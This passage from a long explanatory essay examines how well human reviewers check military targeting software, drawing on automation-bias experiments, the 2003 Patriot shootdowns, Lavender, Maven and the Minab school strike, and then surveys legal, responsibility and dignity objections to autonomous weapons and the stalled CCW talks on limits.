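A later analysis found the same pattern with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and read experiments with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. By 26 October the agents had found 420 usable papers. Teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, since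 the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The automated reading may also contain errors that the researchers' small checks missed.

These experiments do not show that an army should remove its human reviewers once its software becomes more accurate than they are. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which an army should not do. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Reviewers reject 30 of those 50 but also reject 95 of the 950 valid targets. Accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%, but the reviewers prevent 30 wrongful attacks in exchange for 95 missed targets. Anyone who thinks a wrongful attack is more than about three times as bad as a missed target should keep the reviewers.

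### What a check needs

A person can correct a machine's mistakes only with:

- enough time to examine the evidence as well as the machine's conclusion
- information that did not come through the machine
- an understanding of how the machine works and where it tends to fail
- real freedom to refuse, without punishment for a missed target or a low number of strikes

None of these can fully replace another. More time achieves little if the reviewer spends it looking at the same blurred picture that caused the software's error. Two reviewers who look identical on an organisation chart can also differ widely in how many errors they catch. Suppose the software mislabels 5% of targets. A reviewer with separate information might miss one in five of those errors, leaving 1% of all targets wrong, while a reviewer who sees only the software's picture and label might miss four in five, leaving 4% wrong.

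Even when officers are formally allowed to reject targets, most will learn to accept them if rejecting one requires a written report and accepting one takes only a key press, or if their superiors count strikes but not mistakes avoided.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for an operator to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 war against Iraq, crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct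 each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. Hawley warned it in 1992 about relying on automatic operation but, by his account, the warning had no effect.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people. The British Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), set out how the first happened, in the early hours of 23 March local time:

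1. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its electronic friend-or-foe system had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show.
2. The Tornado began its descent. The Patriot's computer compared its flight path with a very broad description of missiles that home in on radars, and found a match. The description covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
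3. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the settings for that code.
4. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.
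5. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The crew followed their rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Humans made the decision, but they had little time, almost no independent information and a poor understanding of how the system could go wrong. They were free to hold fire, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

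Commanders responded by keeping the system in automatic mode but ordering crews to put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Less than two weeks later, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The standby order had left the decision to fire to a person, but the officer made that decision unknowingly, either not knowing what the order to bring launchers to ready would do or forgetting it under pressure.

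General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane suspected an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Hawley largely agreed and blamed the Army's training and culture more than the crews. Breaking Defense quotes him as writing that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

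Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, disagrees about the remedy, arguing that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Ding traces it to too little contact between the Army's users and the contractors while the software was being developed. The British findings support both explanations. Better training might have made the crew wait, and users who knew which missiles Iraq owned could have asked for a narrower description. Changing the software prevents a particular false alarm, while training helps with false alarms that nobody foresaw.

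### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

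People changed their answers 23% of the time. An estimated 20% of those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to follow it in a given case, compared with 25% of those with a moderate amount and 16% of those with the most. A little knowledge apparently made people overconfident in the technology. But when the researchers described the advisers as thoroughly tested, people were more likely to follow the human analyst than the AI.

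Switching shows reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. The participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them were sensible to listen to an adviser that had supposedly been tested extensively. A trained radar operator has better reasons than they did to disagree with an adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser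 as for one still in training, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

This is encouraging, but some of the difference may be stubbornness. The cadets changed their answers much less often overall, and someone who never changes an answer ignores good advice as well as bad. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds, about the same as the public. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include cadets who kept an answer that the advice had just confirmed. It is based on 516 rounds, and one would expect only about 524 AI-advised rounds in total, given five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The experiment also took about 12 minutes and nobody's life depended on it, so it could not measure what happens after months of nearly always correct advice.

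Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people check software least when it is consistently accurate. They made more errors from failing to check it than they did with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. The reviewer would then see a wrong one about every 25 days, after nearly a thousand correct ones in a row. Adam Elkus raised the general problem in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks soon after Work announced his strategy. He called it the "irony of automation", meaning that replacing people to make work easier often creates new difficulties for those who remain.

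People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding uses the same disaster as an example of poor software development, so the system may have contributed more to the error than their account implies. Training people to distrust software would make them less likely to accept its mistakes but more likely to overrule it when it is right.

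### Lavender and the time spent on each name

The Patriot crews faced a single alarm, but software can propose hundreds of targets a day for people to review. The best-known dispute about how carefully people check such targets concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army's Lavender software had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If 10% were wrong and the officer caught none, the officer would approve 144 people who had been wrongly marked.

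The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

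Few people dispute that Israel used software called Lavender to help find suspected militants. They disagree about how long people spent on each name, what else they consulted and how often the result was wrong, and the army has not published records that would settle this. An average time per name would not settle it either, because twenty seconds is plenty if an analyst has already spent a day on the case but almost worthless if it is the only check.

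If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision may have been how much confidence to require. Suppose software gives each person a score out of 100 and commanders lower the threshold from 90 to 80. The list gets longer, and a larger share of it is probably wrong. An officer who then confirms that each name meets the threshold is applying the commanders' decision without checking it.

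### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help staff find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

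One person approving 1,000 targets in a day, without a break, would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in two shifts, with ten on duty at any time, would have about 14 minutes for each target. On the same shifts, 2,000 people could have spent 24 working hours on each. Much of that work was presumably moving and sorting data, which software does better. But somebody who handles a file for hours may also notice that something is wrong with it, and automating the work removes that chance.

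The figures are only averages, and the public does not know how many people approved the targets or how long they took. Planners may have examined many of the targets months before the war, since a military headquarters or an airfield does not move. In that case, the final approval could safely be short, provided someone had recently checked that the site was still what the file described.

One American strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that US officials have variously blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The LA Times investigation pointed to ageing databases and an overlooked note that marked the building as a school. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings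 by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public also does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed an old entry that people had made, whether the reviewer could see the note, or how long the review took.

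The explanations could all be true. An old record could have entered the system, the software could have presented it among hundreds of others, and a hurried reviewer could have assumed that somebody had already checked it. The software would then have worked as designed but still contributed to the error by raising the pace. Investigators could usefully ask whether the same staff, with the same database but a tenth as many targets, would have found the note. If so, the pace was part of the cause; if not, the main fault lay in the records. Who should answer for the deaths is a separate legal and moral question.

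### Improving the check

The West Point results support better training, especially teaching officers how well a system has performed in tests. Better displays should help too, though not every addition to the screen will. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes a comparison of the Patriot with Aegis. It found that displays can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and it recommends consistent designs. The F-18 might have survived if the officer's screen had warned that readying a launcher would fire it.

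Audits would show whether reviewers are catching errors. A military could secretly insert false targets into the list and remove them before anyone could attack them. If reviewers caught 15 out of 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 51% and 91%. That range is imprecise, but much more informative than a signature on every file. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find during weeks when the software makes no mistakes. The main difficulty is making planted errors realistic, because a reviewer who can spot them may still miss real ones.

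Another remedy is to make fewer decisions and examine each more closely. If each target takes two hours to review and ten reviewers are on duty at all times, they can approve 120 targets a day. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 in a day must find more reviewers or explain why the other 880 cannot wait. Strikes on most buildings can wait, unlike strikes on missile launchers that are about to fire.

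A military could instead reserve long reviews for doubtful cases, but it should not rely on the software alone to identify them. The Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have sent few of its mistakes to a human reviewer. Simple rules that don't depend on the software's confidence would work better. The military could require a full review for any target near homes, schools or hospitals, and for any target last confirmed more than a few weeks ago. If the reports about old intelligence are correct, a limit on the age of records would have flagged the school in Minab.

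People could also approve rules instead of individual targets, as a ship's crew does when it turns on an automatic gun. The military's targeting doctrine of April 2026 moves toward this approach, since people are expected to monitor actions that AI starts. Nobody can study a target in 86 seconds, but people have time to think about a rule before the fight. However, a mistake in the rule applies to every target that fits it. The Patriot's description of enemy missiles was such a rule, and it was too broad. Rules therefore need the same independent testing as the software that applies them.

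Where a person still approves each strike, the evidence on dividing work between people and machines suggests giving the reviewer a different job from the machine's. A reviewer who rechecks an image the software has already labelled will often agree with the label. It would be better to check what the software did not examine, such as who uses the building now, when someone last confirmed this, and what stands next door. To do this, the reviewer needs access to other sources and the authority to delay the strike until the answers arrive.

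## The moral and legal objections

Better training, displays and audits can help people catch a machine's mistakes, but many critics of autonomous weapons would object even if mistakes were rare. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) divides the ethical case against these weapons into three objections. The legal objection is that machines cannot make the distinctions that the law of war requires. The responsibility objection is that when such a weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The dignity objection is that a machine should not control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced it is.

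These objections support different limits, though people often treat them as one. The legal objection rules out a weapon only where the weapon cannot follow the law, perhaps over a town but not over open desert, and the objection weakens as the technology improves. Clear rules about who is responsible for a weapon might satisfy the responsibility objection. The dignity objection applies to any weapon that chooses by itself which people to kill, so no improvement in engineering would satisfy it.

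### What the law asks of an attacker

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, and may aim only at fighters and military objects. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target. The legal objection runs as follows:

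1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker fulfils these duties.
2. Fulfilling them takes an understanding of people's intentions and circumstances that machines lack.
3. An attack in which a machine chooses the target is therefore unlawful.

The premise about understanding is easiest to defend when the target is a person. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, summarises the Red Cross's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt people or things the law protects, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to help one side in the conflict against the other. A farmer who shoots at soldiers from a roof probably meets these conditions, while one who shoots at looters does not, though the two might look the same on camera.

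Proportionality is no easier for a machine to judge. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, pointed out that the value of a target changes constantly (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). A bridge matters more an hour before enemy tanks cross it than an hour after. The amount of civilian harm that would be excessive changes with the bridge's value, even though the bridge looks the same.

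Soldiers who are surrendering are no longer lawful targets. Engineers could train the software on an infantry-hunting drone to recognise a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. They would have more trouble with a soldier whose arms are broken, or one who still has a rifle on his back because he is afraid to reach for it. Artillery is lawful even though a crew twenty kilometres away cannot see a soldier raise his hands. But the crew has to stop firing if it learns that the enemy is surrendering, and a drone can film a surrender without any person seeing it.

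A tank alone in a desert is a much easier case. It is a military object, and there are no civilians nearby to harm. A commander can take precautions before launch by choosing an area that scouts have found empty. The software still has to establish that the tank is alone, which may be harder than recognising a tank. Refugees might be resting in its shade, or the crew might have hung out a white flag. A cautious designer could program the drone to break off whenever it detects anyone outside the tank. That rule is stricter than the law and would let some lawful targets escape, but the software would not have to weigh lives against military advantage.

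The objection therefore holds for only some attacks, which is roughly what Heyns concluded. He thought a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found a campaign for robot arms control, would object even to the attack on the tank. He argues that the law requires people to deliberate before they take a life, so a correct result is not enough. He compares this with a court, where a person has a right to a human judge no matter how well a computer performs. A commander who has studied the desert has arguably deliberated, and Asaro himself calls the requirement for human judgement implicit and wants a treaty to state it. But the facts the commander relied on may be wrong or out of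 date. Precautions include calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not lawful, and nobody can do that for a drone that has lost contact.

### Arkin's reply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor". As Asaro describes it, engineers would translate the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and the governor would block any action that broke them. A robot also does not panic, want revenge or need to protect itself. Heyns explains that a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot out of fear, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. If such machines spared more civilians, armies might have a duty to use them.

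In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an American research group on air power, similarly expects responsibly designed weapons to improve the ethical use of force. Heller (2023) adds that critics of these weapons tend to compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well.

But Arkin's governor can only block what the software recognises. A rule against shooting soldiers who surrender is useless if the software mistakes raised hands for an attempt to throw something. Fear also doesn't explain every war crime. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence, which doesn't depend on anyone losing control. Robots would not panic in a village, but they would obey an order to destroy it unless someone had programmed them to refuse,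 and the government that gave the order would probably control the programming.

Nobody has published a comparison of how often soldiers and autonomous weapons break the law under the same conditions, so the available evidence is indirect. In his ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz contrasts guided weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War, which spread bombs over whole districts. Guided weapons make civilian deaths less likely, but people have usually chosen the targets, so the comparison shows the value of better aim rather than of letting machines select targets.

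The evidence about soldiers includes both restraint and crimes. In *Keep the Human in the Loop* (2026), Reed, a veteran, describes manning a machine gun in Iraq in 2009 with a house full of women and children in front of him. The firefight lasted twenty minutes and he never fired. He later served in Ukraine in a company where, according to a former member quoted by the *New York Times*, men shot bound prisoners. Such stories give Arkin's low opinion of soldiers some basis, but they don't show how often soldiers act either way, and machines have too short a record to compare. Arkin's claim is plausible for a robot that can wait until someone shoots at it, but remains untested for a weapon that searches a town.

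### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asked what should happen when a machine does commit an atrocity. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the aircraft calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks there is nobody to charge here:

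1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in a war.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon would do.
3. The commander is not responsible, for the same reason.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that we owe it even to our enemies to have someone accept responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he says, we treat them "like vermin". He allows for accidents, so his objection is to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

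Careless programmers would be to blame. But if they warned the military about a weapon's limits, Sparrow argues, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. He compares holding the makers of a machine that learns for itself responsible for its actions to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

He argues that punishing a machine would count as punishment only if it made the machine suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine capable of that would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his premise about punishment, but punishing any drone that exists today would be meaningless.

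Most replies concern the commander. Sparrow concedes that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will go astray and answer for the result. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He finds child soldiers a closer comparison, because they act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to bear the blame. This comparison somewhat weakens his argument. People do blame officers who send children to fight, partly for giving deadly decisions to someone who could not answer for them.

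The doctrine of command responsibility already makes commanders liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known that it was going to happen and did not try to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for the doctrine to work. It also fits robots awkwardly because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime.

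It is simpler to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to launch. An officer who sends a drone into a crowded town, knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, has personally ordered an unlawful attack. Others have duties too, including the engineers who describe the weapon's limits and the officials who approve it. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can divide responsibility among them. Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by which someone senior accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

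### A failure nobody could foresee

These replies work well when somebody was careless or malicious. Suppose instead that a drone has passed realistic tests, and a commander sends it to hunt missile launchers over desert that scouts have just found empty. A family then drives in on a tractor. Wet plastic on the trailer reflects light in a way no tester had seen, and the drone mistakes the tractor for a launcher and kills the family.

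Everyone did their job properly, so a court should convict no one. The same would be true if a hidden flaw in the steel had made an artillery shell fall short. Both cases leave a gap in responsibility, and Sparrow accepts such accidents as long as they are not typical of the weapon.

The gap is also smaller than it looks. If the drone makes a fatal mistake on one mission in 1,000 and the army flies 500 missions, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 39%. Commanders and officials can foresee that a mission may go wrong, even if they can't foresee which one, and they can answer for whether the campaign was worth the risk. Once investigators discover the problem with the wet plastic, anyone who sends the same drone over farmland should know the risk. Holding people accountable in this way requires good records. Heyns suggested that states might use such weapons only if they carried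 recording devices and someone reviewed the footage after every lethal use.

Accepting a reasonable risk is much less serious than killing a family, and when twenty people each accept a small part of that risk, perhaps none of them will feel answerable for the deaths. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses this problem as a "moral buffer" between people and what their machines do. A blank check would give the relatives someone to hold responsible, but punishing an officer who did nothing wrong is the unfairness Sparrow objects to. The state could pay compensation without convicting anyone, and Heyns suggested relying more on the responsibility of states. He doubted that suing the manufacturer was a fair alternative, because victims would usually have to bring the case from another country and often could not afford it.

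Sparrow's argument therefore supports requiring armies to decide in advance who is responsible for a weapon and to keep records of what it does. It would support a ban only on weapons so unpredictable that failures like this one were normal.

### Killing without a human decision

Heyns also asked whether robots should be allowed to kill people if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He called this the overriding question, because if the answer is no, better performance cannot change it. The argument can be put this way:

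1. Killing someone is so grave that a human being must decide to do it and bear the moral weight of the decision.
2. When a machine selects and attacks a person, no human being has made that decision.
3. The killing therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

Asaro argues on human rights grounds that taking a life without a considered human decision is arbitrary. The Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) is more tentative. It concludes that concerns about dignity, responsibility and human agency could together rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and could limit those that target objects.

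The argument seems to apply to mines as well, since nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on one. Heyns and Sparrow accept this, and Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning landmines.

Artillery is a harder case for those who argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Gunners who shell a trench don't know who is in it. If a human decision to attack the trench is enough to respect the soldiers' dignity, a commander who sends a drone to kill them has made the same decision. If someone must decide about each individual, most shelling and bombing violates dignity too, and the argument is no longer specifically about machines. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon teaching and research centre, places AI in a long line of weapons, starting with artillery, that put distance between attackers and their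 victims. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from these earlier ones by arguing that they fail to show respect for enemy combatants. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), called the distinction illusory.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing in a personal capacity, asked what "dignity" could mean here (ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). If it means the value of a being who can make choices, every weapon that kills destroys it. If it means humanity's high rank among beings, then being killed by something of lower rank violates it, but so would being killed by a virus.

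A defender could answer that a drone compares each person with a description and attacks those who match, while a shell does not select its victims. On this view, the wrong lies in being selected for death by something that cannot understand death. This distinguishes drones from artillery, but the objection would then not apply to mines, which do not select anyone either. The view also implies that a drone that attacks only armed men wrongs them in a way that a bomb dropped on their whole village would not.

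The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) notes the practical difficulty that violations of dignity would often be invisible, since people near an explosion may have no way of knowing whether a pilot or a program chose the target. It adds that China, in its submissions to the UN talks, raised essentially all of the Red Cross's objections except the one about dignity.

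None of this refutes someone who is sure of the first premise, but acting on that premise could mean more civilian deaths. If human decisions in some campaign would wrongly kill ten civilians and machine decisions five, anyone who treats dignity as overriding must accept five more deaths so that a person decides. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* counts it as an advantage that better technology cannot make the dignity argument obsolete, as it could the legal one. But this also means that no evidence could change the mind of someone who holds the dignity argument.

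Heyns also wanted to keep people involved because soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not. This reason is easier to test against experience. In 2022, Reed asked his platoon commander in Ukraine for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post. It was a lawful target, but the commander refused because the sector was quiet and the Russians would take revenge. A drone with orders to attack enemy positions would have dropped the grenade. The commander could have kept the drone on the ground, but only if he had thought about it before launch.

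### What one platoon leader's judgement added

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. In the twentieth hour, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

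His judgement did not prevent the mistake, because all his information supported the same conclusion. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, since soldiers who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to assume any movement is the enemy. Ramos accepts that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His story is a good argument for giving a platoon leader such software, but it is not evidence that the leader sees the battlefield more clearly than a machine would.

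Ramos did, however, answer for the mistake. He had made the decision, could explain it, and accepted the blame at once. A machine acting on the same reports might well have fired too, but the officer who launched it would have had to ask specialists why, and could have said truthfully that he had not chosen the target. The episode therefore supports the responsibility objection better than the legal one.

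Ramos goes further, arguing that AI "structurally cannot" replace people in close combat on the ground, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The example shows how hard the task is, but soldiers get such cases wrong too. "Cannot" is also a prediction about technology, which his experience in 2009 does not establish. His distinction between the open ocean and a city street is more persuasive, because it follows from the same differences that separate the tank in the desert from the surrendering soldier.

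### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have combined the three objections into one demand for meaningful human control over the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps diplomats talk without first agreeing on what autonomy is. The ambiguity also hides disagreements. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity will want a person to decide on every attack against people, while someone worried about the law may be satisfied with limits on where and for how long a weapon can search.

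Nearly everyone who uses the phrase "meaningful human control" agrees that it takes more than pressing a button. Any useful check needs time, training and information, and Asaro also wants the person who decides to be accountable for the decision. According to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield*, one proposed American law would require meaningful human control and, for five years, a check of AI-selected targets against a source that does not use AI.

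Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offer a more exact definition with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would act differently if the morally important facts were different. If children were near a target, for example, it would detect them and hold fire. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. They cite an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

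The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both.

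This definition does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

An example shows how this differs from the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Suppose an army wants to send a drone into a valley to hunt tanks for two hours without radio contact. The drone recognises tanks reliably but cannot detect people. Scouts found the valley empty this morning, and a village lies over the next ridge.

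| Standard | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Do officials think the commander can exercise enough judgement by choosing the valley and the two hours? | Could pass |
| Meaningful human control, strict reading | Does a person decide on each attack? | Fails |
| Meaningful human control, philosophers' version | Would the drone hold fire if villagers came near a tank, and does someone responsible understand its limits? | Fails as planned, but the army could fix it |

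Under the philosophers' version, the drone fails the tracking condition because it would attack the same way whether or not villagers were there. The army could add a sensor that detects people, or leave the drone as it is and change the circumstances by closing the road from the village or limiting the search to the few minutes after a scout's report. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars could have their own lanes.) To meet the tracing condition, the army would have to make sure the commander knows that the drone cannot detect people, because an officer who has only watched it destroy tanks at a demonstration might assume that it can.

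The Pentagon's reviewers could ask the same questions and refuse to approve the drone, but their standard does not specify which answers are good enough. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. Such a definition could make the two standards much more similar.

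The philosophers' version also leaves much undecided. It requires the drone to respond to the villagers, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will do so perfectly and that someone must set a reasonable threshold. If a new sensor detected people 95% of the time, the army would still have to decide whether that was enough for a valley next to a village.

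## Attempts to agree on limits between states

An army can decide how reliably a drone must detect villagers before it may search for targets near them, but that decision does not bind the opposing army. Governments have discussed common limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of such weapons but could not agree to negotiate binding rules.

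### A veto for every member

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The convention is mainly a framework. Its rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Each country chooses which protocols to join.

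Members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal that the other 127 support. Any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, as the Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A new protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, so a government that disliked one could simply stay out. But blocking the protocol also prevents a rule that might later embarrass that government or make its allies reluctant to fight alongside it.

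Members can use the veto at every stage, including the decision whether to negotiate. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so the experts spent three years drafting a text without knowing whether it would ever become law.

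Votes elsewhere show much more support for rules. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 156 states backed a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign coalition. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Within the CCW, only 66 members, just over half, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, though Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in all.

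### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most of these states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. It would restrict all the rest.

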